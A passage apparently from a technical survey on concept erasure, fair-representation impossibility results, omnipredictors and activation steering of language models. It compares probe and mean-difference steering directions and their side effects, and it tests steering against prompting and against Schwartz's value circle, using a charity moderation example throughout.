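Part of the remaining leakage comes from small samples. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 coordinates with only about 100 images that showed a tube and no pneumothorax. When the researchers instead fitted it on the vectors to be released, the linear attacker's score fell to about chance within both diagnoses (0.502 and 0.483), and the neural network's fell to 0.655. With LEACE fitted the same way, the neural network scored 0.740. A hospital releasing a fixed, fully labeled collection could fit TC-LEACE on the released vectors, though the researchers didn't measure diagnostic accuracy in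 that setting.

Another published method made the leak worse. Much as Oracle LEACE does, it uses each patient's known tube status to subtract the difference between the average vectors of patients with and without a tube. That difference includes the effect of pneumothorax, so two patients with the same diagnosis get different shifts if only one had a tube, and an attacker can detect the shift. The neural network's AUROC within diagnoses rose from 0.877 on the original vectors to 0.944.

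### Weaker associations

The hospital data contain only one pair of labels, so the researchers also used four embedding models to test 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In one pair, the task was to detect smiling and the attribute to hide was high cheekbones. The absolute value of the association *a* ranged from zero to 0.68.

LEACE barely reduced conditional leakage. The best attackers still had an average AUROC within task labels of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the model, and kept 92% to 97% of their original advantage over chance. TC-LEACE lowered the AUROC further, but by less than 0.01.

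TC-LEACE clearly improved accuracy only when the attribute was strongly associated with the task. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss on photographs that differed in the hidden attribute, a gain of about 0.02 in AUROC. In the weakest third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not significant on the test the researchers had chosen in advance, after they corrected for multiple tests. For weakly associated attributes, ordinary LEACE is about as good and needs fewer labels.

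### Which association to keep

The choice between the two methods also depends on values. Suppose posts in one dialect endorse violence more often in the charity's data. LEACE would give both dialects the same average linear score, so the charity would tend to miss endorsements in one or wrongly flag posts in the other. TC-LEACE would let the averages differ to the extent explained by the labels.

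TC-LEACE is only as fair as the labels. If volunteers misread jokes in an unfamiliar dialect as endorsements, it preserves the resulting association as if it were legitimate. The charity would have to correct the labels first, for example by having speakers of the dialect review them. A hospital has a similar problem if doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group than in another when the symptoms are the same.

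### Vectors for any task

TC-LEACE protects an attribute with respect to one known task. A provider that releases vectors to thousands of customers can't fit a separate version for each, and might prefer vectors that are safe for every purpose.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved that one natural form of this goal is impossible when every input has some chance of getting each label, as happens when people label emotions in photographs. In this form, the vectors should be useful for a task but reveal no more about any other attribute than the task label does. The proof shows that they must reveal more about some attribute, by a factor at least as large as their usefulness. For example, if the vectors raise accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task from 50% to 90%, there are attributes that someone with the vectors and the label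 can guess correctly about 1.8 times as often as someone with only the label. If the input determines the label, the provider can achieve the goal by sharing just the label.

The theorem doesn't identify these attributes, and they may be harmless. It rules out a guarantee covering every attribute, but the hospital can still try to protect tube status.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, asked a similar question about fairness. Their answer depends on who uses the vectors:

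- A malicious user wants to harm a group. Vectors are safe from this user only if every classifier that anyone could build on them is fair.
- An accuracy-driven user ignores fairness and wants the fewest errors. Here it is enough that the most accurate classifiers are fair.
- A fairness-driven user looks for a classifier that is both fair and accurate. The vectors only need to make one possible.

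The charity is a fairness-driven user of its own vectors. In principle, it never needs to erase anything, because extra information only adds to the classifiers it can choose from, though it also gives a malicious user more ways to discriminate. In practice, erasure may help a charity with too few labels to find the fair classifier.

Their first result concerns demographic parity, which requires a classifier to flag the same share of each group. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of posts in each of two dialects. On a new platform, speakers of the first dialect write only the kinds of posts it flags, and speakers of the second write only the kinds it doesn't. The classifier now flags all of the first group's posts and none of the second's, although neither the vectors nor the classifier has changed. A population like this exists for every classifier that doesn't give the same output for everyone.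 So no useful vectors can guarantee demographic parity on all populations.

### Two tasks on the same population

Keeping the population fixed isn't enough if the vectors must serve two tasks. Lechner and colleagues used equalized odds here, which requires each group to have the same rate of missed cases and the same rate of false alarms. Suppose a hospital's vectors allow perfect diagnosis of both pneumonia and fractures, and that its patients are distributed as follows:

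| Per 100 patients | Both | Pneumonia only | Fracture only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Women | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

A malicious user could report the pneumonia classifier's answers as fracture diagnoses. This would miss 40 of the men's 50 fractures (80%) but only 30 of the women's 50 (60%). Reporting the fracture classifier's answers as pneumonia diagnoses happens to satisfy equalized odds, because half the patients of each sex have a fracture, whether or not they have pneumonia.

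Both swaps can satisfy it only if three ratios are the same for men and women: "both" to "pneumonia only", "both" to "fracture only", and "fracture only" to "neither". All four columns would then be in the same proportions for men and women, so each condition would be equally common in both groups. Here pneumonia is twice as common in women, so the two swaps cannot both satisfy it. Lechner and colleagues proved that the same is true for any two different tasks unless each label is equally common in both groups.

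A user who chose predictions from these vectors to maximize accuracy would make no errors and therefore satisfy equalized odds for both tasks. The theorem is about protection from deliberate misuse. For honest users, a change of population is a greater risk. Lechner and colleagues also showed that nearly any imperfect classifier badly violates equalized odds on some population.

They also warned that two features can each be useless for telling two groups apart but identify the group exactly when combined. This happens, for instance, if the features agree for every member of one group and disagree for every member of the other. If the charity erases dialect from its vectors and then adds keyword counts to catch specialized terms, it has to test the combination for dialect again.

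### Approximate guarantees

In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) got more useful results by assuming that the population stays the same and by accepting approximate fairness. They call vectors α-fair if the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of vectors is at most α. No classifier can then identify the group with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two groups) above 1/2 + α/2. They call vectors β-discriminative for a task if some classifier achieves a balanced accuracy of at least 1 − β/2 on it.

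With α-fair vectors, the two groups' rates of yes answers differ by at most α, as in the earlier check on linear classifiers. Shen and colleagues proved that six other measures of unfairness, including violations of equalized odds, are at most a constant times the larger of α and β. These bounds hold for any user, even a malicious one, and for tasks the provider never considered, as long as the vectors predict the task well.

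The two numbers can't both be zero if the task label is more common in one group. Let *r* be the share of people who have the attribute, *q* the share who have the task label, and *a* the difference between the groups' rates of that label. The bound in their paper simplifies to

β ≥ r(1 − r) · a(a − α) / [q(1 − q)].

For the chest tubes, *r* is 0.074, *q* is 0.166 and *a* is 0.77. If the vectors hid tube status completely, β would be at least 0.29, so no classifier using them could diagnose pneumothorax with a balanced accuracy above about 85%. Any classifier using them would have to flag the same share of patients with and without tubes. To catch every treated pneumothorax, it would have to flag at least 88% of patients without tubes, although only 11% of those patients have pneumothorax.

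The guarantees can also be too loose to use. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues trained vectors to hide gender in US census data without giving the training procedure any information about the eventual task, which was predicting high income. A neural network's balanced accuracy on gender fell from 84.6% to 57.3%, but its accuracy on income also fell considerably, from 81.1% to 68.1%. The gap between the rates at which men and women received positive predictions shrank from 17.7 to 2.9 percentage points, well below the guaranteed maximum of 14.6. Among people who really had high incomes, the gap shrank from 9.6 to 3.8 points, but the guarantee allowed any gap up to 100 points.

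### One outcome, many costs

Different users sometimes agree on what to predict and disagree only about which mistakes are worse. A small charity may want few false alarms, while a larger one with the same definition of endorsement wants to miss nothing. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, each can choose its own threshold.

A linear probe's probabilities may not be accurate enough for this. Suppose a post has two positive coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and its true probability of endorsing violence is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). With a threshold of 1/11 (about 9%), the best rule flags posts with 10x₁ > x₂. With an 80% threshold, it flags posts with x₁ > 4x₂. Both rules are linear, but their weights differ, so moving the cutoff of one probe can't produce both.

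Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, showed how to train one predictor that serves many costs. A loss function assigns a penalty to each combination of outcome and action. An omnipredictor *f* is defined relative to a set of loss functions and a comparison class C, such as all linear classifiers on the frozen vectors. For every loss ℓ in the set, there must be a function k_ℓ such that

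average loss of k_ℓ(f(x)) ≤ average loss of the best c in C + δ,

where δ is a small error. The function k_ℓ chooses the action that would be best if the predictions were true probabilities, so a user who changes the costs doesn't need new data or training.

Their construction uses multicalibration. It sorts posts into cells and predicts for each post the share of endorsements in its cell. Within each cell, no classifier in C may have more than a tiny covariance with the true label. The proof considers one cell with share *p* and any competitor *c*:

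1. Replace *c*'s outputs with their average for endorsements and their average for other posts. If the loss is convex, this can't increase the average loss.
2. Because the covariance is tiny, the two averages are nearly equal, so *c* does little better than giving every post in the cell the same answer.
3. The best single answer for the cell is k_ℓ(p), which is what the omnipredictor gives.

Gopalan and colleagues proved this for convex losses that don't change too abruptly. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes that multicalibration requires many examples and that two weaker conditions are enough. The predictions must be right on average among inputs that get the same prediction, and their errors must be uncorrelated with every classifier in C. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes how these conditions also cover non-convex losses and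 extends the idea to losses that depend on information about the individual.

A low loss doesn't guarantee fairness or even correct averages. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, using outcomes that no classifier in C can predict. Suppose endorsements are such an outcome and make up half of all posts. A constant prediction of 50% is then an omnipredictor, because nothing in C does better. Moving any prediction toward the truth can't raise the loss, so a predictor that assigns 100% to every endorsement and 50% to every other post is also an omnipredictor. Its predictions average 75%, although only 50% of the posts are endorsements.

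A charity that wants good decisions for each dialect therefore has to ask for them. Gopalan and colleagues showed that if C includes combinations of each group with each classifier, and there are enough labeled posts from each group, the predictor does nearly as well within every group as the best classifier for that group.

Omnipredictors avoid the impossibility results because the population and the outcome stay fixed and only the loss function changes. They are guaranteed only to match the comparison class, so they can't make up for information missing from the provider's vectors. Two charities that disagree about whether defending armed resistance counts as endorsing it are predicting different outcomes, so each needs its own labels.

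## Changing a model's behavior with a steering vector

A steering vector changes an activation while the provider's model is still running, so the later layers can produce different text, whereas probes and erasure work on vectors the model has already computed.

Suppose the charity uses an open-weight chat model to draft replies to people who report posts. The drafts often sound too certain. For example, the model might write that the police have seen a post when nobody at the charity knows whether they have. The charity would like the drafts to be clear about what it doesn't know.

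### The procedure

1. Collect contrasting examples. For each of 100 questions, the charity writes one reply that admits uncertainty and one that doesn't.
2. Run the model on every reply and record its activation at one layer, for instance at the last word.
3. Subtract the average activation of the overconfident replies from the average of the candid ones. The result is the mean difference *v*.
4. While the model writes a new draft, replace the activation *h* at that layer with *h* + *a*·*v*, and let the remaining layers continue from there.

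The number *a* sets the strength. At *a* = 0 the model's behavior is unchanged, and a negative *a* pushes it toward overconfidence. Because both replies answer the same question, the topic mostly cancels out of *v*, but any other difference between the two sets remains. If the candid replies are longer, for example, the vector will probably make drafts longer too.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) followed this recipe with 100 items, using half to compute the vector and half to test it. The model always output its most probable next word, so any difference between two outputs came from *a* rather than chance. The researchers also ran the model at *a* = 0 to check that their setup reproduced the original responses.

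### Layer, strength and side effects

Those researchers chose layer 40 because it was in the middle of a range of layers where a probe worked about equally well, and because half the network came after it and could act on the change. Many other researchers simply use a middle layer.

A party can choose the strength by trying several values and keeping the best, but it needs separate prompts for the final test. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths for each concept on ten instructions, chose the best strength using five of the instructions, and reported its results on the other five. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, increasing the strength made the intended concept more prominent up to a point, then less prominent.

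A given value of *a* can mean very different things in different models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, worked with activations whose typical length was about 10 in one model and 40,000 in another. They therefore scaled the push to the activation's own length:

h → h + a‖h‖w,

where *w* is a direction of length 1. At *a* = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as the activation.

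They measured side effects by comparing the model's next-word probabilities with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences. If p₀ are the original probabilities and p_a the steered ones, the side effect is

K = average over sentences of Σ_y p₀(y) log[p₀(y)/p_a(y)].

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if steering changes nothing. The limits on K ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028. If a model gave two words a 50% chance each, shifting them to 53% and 47% would produce a K of 0.0018. Comparing directions at the same K prevents one from scoring better just because it changes the model's predictions more.

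A small K on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee that a whole reply to a frightened person will be fine. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested behaviors directly in three models and found that steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering "initiative" affected 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9. The most common pattern was a shift between elaborate and terse replies, but removing that shift still left about half of the side effects. The charity should therefore check the length of its drafts first, then look for other changes. It should also repeat its checks whenever it changes *a*, since Hewitt found a vector that steered for different tasks at different strengths.

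### Why the best probe is a different direction

Reusing a trained probe's weights as a steering vector can go wrong. Suppose, for example, that activations have two coordinates, and that overconfident replies average (0, 0) while candid ones average (2, 1). Within each group, the coordinates are uncorrelated, and the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25.

The mean difference is (2, 1). A probe should rely more on the second coordinate, which moves less but is much less noisy. If both groups have normal distributions with these variances, the best linear probe divides each part of the mean difference by its variance:

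(2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4).

This direction is 56 degrees away from the mean difference. It is a better detector, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.81 for scores along (2, 1).

A typical overconfident reply starts at (0, 0), and the distance between the two averages is about 2.24. Moving the reply that far along the mean difference takes it to (2, 1), where the typical candid reply lies. Moving it the same distance along the probe direction takes it to (0.28, 2.22). The first coordinate has hardly changed, and the second is 2.4 standard deviations above the candid average. A probe would classify this reply as candid with high confidence, but few real replies have such an activation, so it is hard to predict how the later layers will process it.

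The probe's weights show how much each part of the activations counts toward the score, not how activations change when the property changes. In this example, real replies with higher probe scores differ on average from those with lower scores along (2, 1), even though the probe computes the score with (0.5, 4). Sadeghi and Becker cite the general result that multiplying the best probe by the activations' covariance matrix gives the mean difference, up to a scale factor.

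None of this proves that the mean difference steers best. The probe direction could work better if the later layers respond mainly to the second coordinate. That depends on the provider's model, so a party has to measure it.

### Testing probes and vectors on the same directions

Sadeghi and Becker measured it in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and positive and negative Yelp reviews. For each model and concept, they tested 14 directions running from a probe to the mean difference Δμ. Apart from the mean difference itself, the directions came from

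w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ_W is the covariance within the groups and I is the identity matrix. A small λ adjusts for variance, as a probe does, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per coordinate. In the two-coordinate example, λ = τ gives a direction 26 degrees from the mean difference, and λ = 10τ gives one 4 degrees away.

For truthfulness, the steering effect was the rise in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the likeliest false one. For sentiment, the researchers added "Overall, the experience was" to the start of a review and measured the shift toward positive words.

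Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 along the mean difference. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference. The table shows steering effects at equal side effects, with the mean difference's effect set to 1. "Best" is the direction that did best on one held-out set, scored on another.

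| Concept and model | λ = τ | Best | λ = τ, matched texts | Best, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

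For truthfulness, a direction that detected the concept almost perfectly steered only 21% to 64% as well as the mean difference in the main tests. In LLaMA and Qwen, most of this shortfall arose because the directions near the best probe pointed largely away from the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed only slightly stronger steering to compensate.

On sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference when the probes used up to 120 words of each review and the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the added phrase. When both used the same texts, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The high values for Gemma on truthfulness also overstate the gain, because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's own effect by two thirds.

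The separation between probing and steering was much more stable than these gains. It held in all six combinations with matched texts. Sadeghi and Becker also tested ten layers in each model for both concepts, and the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where the mean difference didn't make true answers more likely. In 55 of the 60, the two ranges of best directions didn't overlap. The result also held in the four combinations where rotating activations toward a direction, instead of adding it, could reach the same side effect.

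The study covers few concepts, and a larger margin for the true answer doesn't always change which answer the model gives. Still, a good probe may not be a good steering vector.

### Carrying directions to another model

Sadeghi and Becker also asked whether one model's directions work in another. They fitted a linear map from model A's activations to model B's on 12,800 neutral texts, without concept labels. If h_B ≈ M·h_A + b, then adding δ to model A's activations corresponds to adding M·δ to model B's. Transferring a probe from A to B requires the reverse map, because the transferred probe must produce the same score from B's activations as the original did from A's.

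Two concepts and six ordered pairs of models gave twelve tests. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance that the receiving model's own probe had. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of the 12 tests this share was smaller than the probe's.

Most of these results were inconclusive by the standards the researchers had set in advance. They called a direction strongly shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. In one test the probe was strongly shared and the steering vector weakly shared, and in two tests both were strongly shared. The other nine tests fit none of the researchers' categories, mostly because the steering vector kept between 50% and 80%.

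Probes probably transfer better than steering vectors, but it is hard to say by how much. All twelve tests use the same three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects many of them. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral texts, which may account for part of the steering loss. AUROC compresses differences near its maximum, but on a scale that avoids this, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and still did better than the vectors in 9 of 12 tests.

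### Steering compared with prompting

The charity could also just tell the model in its prompt to admit uncertainty. AxBench is the broadest test of whether steering works better than prompting. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two versions of Google's Gemma 2 bring each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

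| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's results and extends them to many more concepts and to ordinary trained probes. Prompting steered far better than either method. Its average score rose from 0.71 with the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 with the larger one, while the mean difference stayed at 0.24.

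The test does suit prompting, because its topics are easy to name in a sentence. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives a typical steering prompt, which tells the model to mention programming constructs and data structures even where they are irrelevant, and then asks how to make a cake. A charity would find it harder to describe how candid a reply should be, though its volunteers could recognize the right degree of candor in examples.

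Labeled examples can also yield a better vector than the mean difference. ReFT-r1 keeps the model's weights frozen and trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more likely. It scored more than twice as high as the mean difference, and on an early layer of the smaller model it came close to prompting (0.633 versus 0.698). Training it takes more computation, but anyone can do it if the model's weights are open.

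### Predicting where a vector will fail

A steering vector that improves replies on average can still make many of them worse. Suppose it makes 70% of the charity's drafts two points more candid and the other 30% one point less candid. Average candor rises by 1.1 points, but nearly a third of the people who write in get a worse reply.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. He tracked the share of questions on which steering moved the model away from the intended answer. Two measurements on the training examples predicted which behaviors could be steered reliably.

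One measurement is how well the individual pairs of examples agree. Suppose half the pairs differ by (1, 1) and half by (1, −1). The mean difference is (1, 0), and its cosine with each pair's difference is 0.71. If the pairs instead differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean difference is still (1, 0), but the cosine drops to 0.32, so the steering vector matches no pair well. The other measurement is how well the two groups separate along the steering vector. A high probe score doesn't guarantee this separation, because the probe may separate the groups along a different direction while they overlap along the mean difference.

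Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompts. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. Rewording the examples is therefore unlikely to help when a behavior steers badly. He concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates how the model represents the behavior. His evidence comes from one older model choosing between two answers, so the charity would still have to test steering on whole drafts.

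*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) estimates how well steering will work from the provider's model itself. The test applies the model's final step, which scores every possible next word, to activations from earlier layers. The share of prompts for which the correct word scores highest measures how directly a layer's activations lead to the answer. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the highest share at any layer predicted how strongly the best steering vector worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. "Continent" reached about 70% and steered well, while steering had little effect on concepts about odd and even numbers, which stayed below 5%.

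Adding *v* to an activation changes the word scores by roughly the final step's response to *v*. Steering works if that response favors the wanted word. Otherwise, it shifts the scores toward other words. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe classified concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. To make the model answer "Paris" instead of "London", Billa had to steer at layer 22 of 26, because steering at the middle layer had no effect.

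Steering at a later layer can strengthen one effect and weaken another. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests of LLaMA, the effect on sentiment rose from 0.30 at layer 10 to 1.14 at layer 28, while the effect on truthfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.01. The comparison is rough because they set the side-effect budget separately for each layer. They measured sentiment by the next word, as Billa did, and truthfulness over a whole answer, which may explain the opposite trends. Billa validated his method only on one-word answers. He suggests not attempting mean-difference steering if the share never reaches 5%, and considers it likely to work above 10%. These thresholds are useful for a concept like "Paris", but less so for candor in a long reply, where there is no single correct next word.

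### Control directions

Steering may change a model's output for reasons other than the vector's particular direction. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with prompts that contained ten worked examples of a task, such as English words and their Spanish translations. They scrambled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. To restore it, they built a steering vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention components on the correct prompts, and added the vector at one layer to the model's activations on the scrambled prompts. For comparison, they replaced the last word's activations at that layer and every later one with those from the correct prompt.

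In Llama, the vector produced 82% of the reference effect on translation. Four other directions of the same length produced between −32% and 9%, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, where the task was putting verbs into the past tense, the vector produced 54% of the reference effect. A random direction produced 18%, but three other directions produced more than the vector did, between 61% and 67%.

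Two of those three came from differences between correct and scrambled prompts for the same task, so their success isn't surprising. The third was the vector for a different task, and it worked at least as well as the vector for the correct one. The title finding of *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) suggests a similar problem with moral concepts. The charity can check for this problem by comparing its candor vector with two others of the same length, one random and one for an unrelated property.

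### Activations that no prompt can produce

Some researchers argue that steering works by moving a model into states that no prompt could produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) give a proof in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, and each prompt leads to exactly one activation at a given layer and position. Activations can vary continuously, so the ones that prompts produce are isolated points. For a steered activation to match one of them, *v* would have to move one point exactly onto another. Mishra and colleagues prove that this has zero probability for mean-difference vectors, if the model uses smooth functions and started training from random weights. Even a vector designed to produce a match at one word fails to produce one at the next.

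The theorem is correct but weaker than it sounds. It applies to any nonzero strength, so even a push too small to change a single word of the output produces an activation that no prompt can match exactly. The lack of an exact match therefore doesn't show that prompts can't produce the same behavior. The distance between steered activations and ordinary ones matters more, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question open. Their proof also ignores the rounding of numbers in real computers, though a test with a heavily rounded model gave similar results.

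Their experiments, on three models with at most about a billion parameters, are more informative. When they searched for the prompt whose activations were closest to the steered ones, they usually found the original prompt. They also put up to 64 examples of the desired behavior into the prompt. With enough examples, the model began to behave as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones, so the same behavior can evidently arise in different ways inside a model.

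Shih and colleagues found that their effective vectors were 26 times as long as the typical change in activation between the scrambled and correct prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. When they shortened the vectors to the natural length, the effect nearly vanished. Copying the correct prompt's activation into the same layer also did almost nothing. At least in these cases, the vectors didn't work by recreating the state that a correct prompt produces at that layer. The researchers had selected one strongly steerable task and one layer per model, so other vectors may work at shorter lengths.

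Steering can also come closer to prompting, if that is the aim. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how well steering methods reproduce the activations that a prompt would cause. Some methods that change every layer reproduced those activations faithfully at some layers, even though their vectors had little in common.

An unusual activation isn't a problem in itself for the charity, since people will judge the drafts by their content. But if the provider tested the model only with prompts, the charity can't rely on those tests and has to repeat any it cares about with the vector switched on. Published demonstrations of steering don't show whether a prompt could achieve the same behavior, so a customer who has only an API should also be careful with them.

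### Where steering helps

Steering has beaten prompting on some tasks. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a method that scored 75% to 151% higher than the mean difference on AxBench. Prompting still scored higher there, but the new method beat it in all three models on TruthfulQA, the BIG5 test and a test of emotion. Steering thus seems more competitive with prompting when the target is a manner of responding, which is closer to what the charity wants, than when it is a topic.

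A user's text also can't remove a steering vector, though it can still influence the steered model. By contrast, Wu and colleagues note that users can get around prompts, for example with cleverly worded requests.

Sadeghi and Becker ran the experiment closest to the charity's problem, steering models toward saying "I don't know". They asked 4,000 factual questions, and the prompt already told the models to give this reply when they didn't know the answer. Each model answered every question six times. An error counted as uncertain if no answer was correct and the model repeated its main answer at most twice in the other five, and as confident if it repeated it at least four times. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more of the answers in each group became "I don't know" under steering.

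| | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering removed many uncertain errors with a modest loss of correct answers, even when the model already had an explicit instruction. A stricter prompt might have achieved some of this too. Steering had little effect on confident errors, so if the charity's model always outputs the assurance that the police have seen a post, this kind of vector probably won't stop it.

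The researchers then used a probe to decide which questions to steer. In LLaMA, this reduced the loss of correct answers from 7 points to 2 but kept only 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. In Qwen, the loss fell from 3 points to 0.8, and 84% of the gain remained. Only Qwen passed the test they had set in advance, keeping at least 80% of the gain with no more than half the loss. Steering every question more weakly would also have reduced the loss. But when both methods lost the same share of correct answers, steering only the flagged questions caught more uncertain errors in all three models: 29% versus 25% in LLaMA, 25% versus 12% in Qwen, and 17% versus 15% in Gemma. Someone with access to a model's weights can therefore use the probe direction to choose when to intervene and the mean-difference direction to make the change.

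## Steering a model toward chosen human values

Steering a chat model toward one human value may unintentionally change others. For example, a charity might want its model's drafts to put more weight on the personal safety of the people who write in, without the same vector making the drafts less tolerant of a minority that some of those people blame for an attack. Psychologists have a theory of which values tend to change together, and researchers have begun to test steering vectors against it.

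### Schwartz's circle

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people across cultures share a set of basic values and differ mainly in how they rank them. He arranged the values in a circle, with values that support each other, such as caring for one's own group and concern for all people, side by side and values that conflict, such as self-direction and conformity, on opposite sides. The circle has four broad regions: openness to change, self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and self-transcendence (care for other people and for nature). People's answers to questionnaires match this arrangement only approximately.

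*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 20 values and spaced them 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values *k* steps apart is cos(18° × *k*), which is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 at five steps and −1 at ten. Tolerance lies directly opposite personal security in this version, so the theory predicts the side effect the charity fears.

### Twenty vectors and seven methods

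The researchers built about 26,400 contrast pairs, each with a question, a positive answer that appeals to a value and a negative answer that doesn't. Nearly all came from a collection of 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers had labeled with values. They turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its supporting premise as the positive answer. A language model wrote the negative answer in one of six ways, for example by disputing the cost of a policy or citing a case where it had failed. In a manual check of 100 generated answers, 89 were valid.

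People wrote most of the positive answers and a model wrote the negative ones, so a mean difference also contains the difference between human and machine prose. To address this, the researchers subtracted the average of the 20 value vectors from each vector before comparing them, which removes anything they all share. They also had a model reword every question and answer, and the mean-difference vectors matched the circle about as well as before.

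Four of the seven steering methods start from the activations that positive and negative answers produce. One uses the difference between the means of the two sets. SphericalSteer rotates activations toward this mean difference, SAS takes the difference between sparse features of the activations, and ODESteer moves an activation in small steps toward the positive side of a classifier. The other three methods, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, search for a change that makes the positive answer more likely, whatever its direction.

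The table shows the rank correlation between the vectors' similarities and the circle's predictions, using 200 contrast pairs per value. The gain is how many percentage points more often the model chose the answer that fits the intended value over one that doesn't.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: match | Qwen3.5-9B: gain | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Llama 3.1 8B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |
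| Mean difference | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the last three methods change the answer through shortcuts, without using the model's own representation of the value. The Qwen results support this, because OPT steered about as well as SAS even though its vectors hardly resembled the circle. A coarser test with six moral foundations split the methods into the same two groups.

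Even the best match is moderate, since a correlation of 0.51 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, is too small because its calculation assumes that the 190 pairs of values are independent, when they come from only 20 vectors. These results are also for pretrained models. In the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what the charity would use, the match for the mean difference fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Larger models generally matched better than smaller ones of the same family.

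The labels may account for some of the match. Many arguments were labeled with several values, so each argument yielded nearly three pairs on average. If one argument serves as an example of both tradition and conformity, the two vectors will resemble each other for that reason alone. When the researchers favored arguments with a single label, which then made up about half of the data, the match for the mean difference fell to 0.32 in Qwen and 0.43 in Llama. The match for the unsteered activations fell by almost half. The change in the mix of arguments could also have contributed to these drops.

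### What happened to the other values

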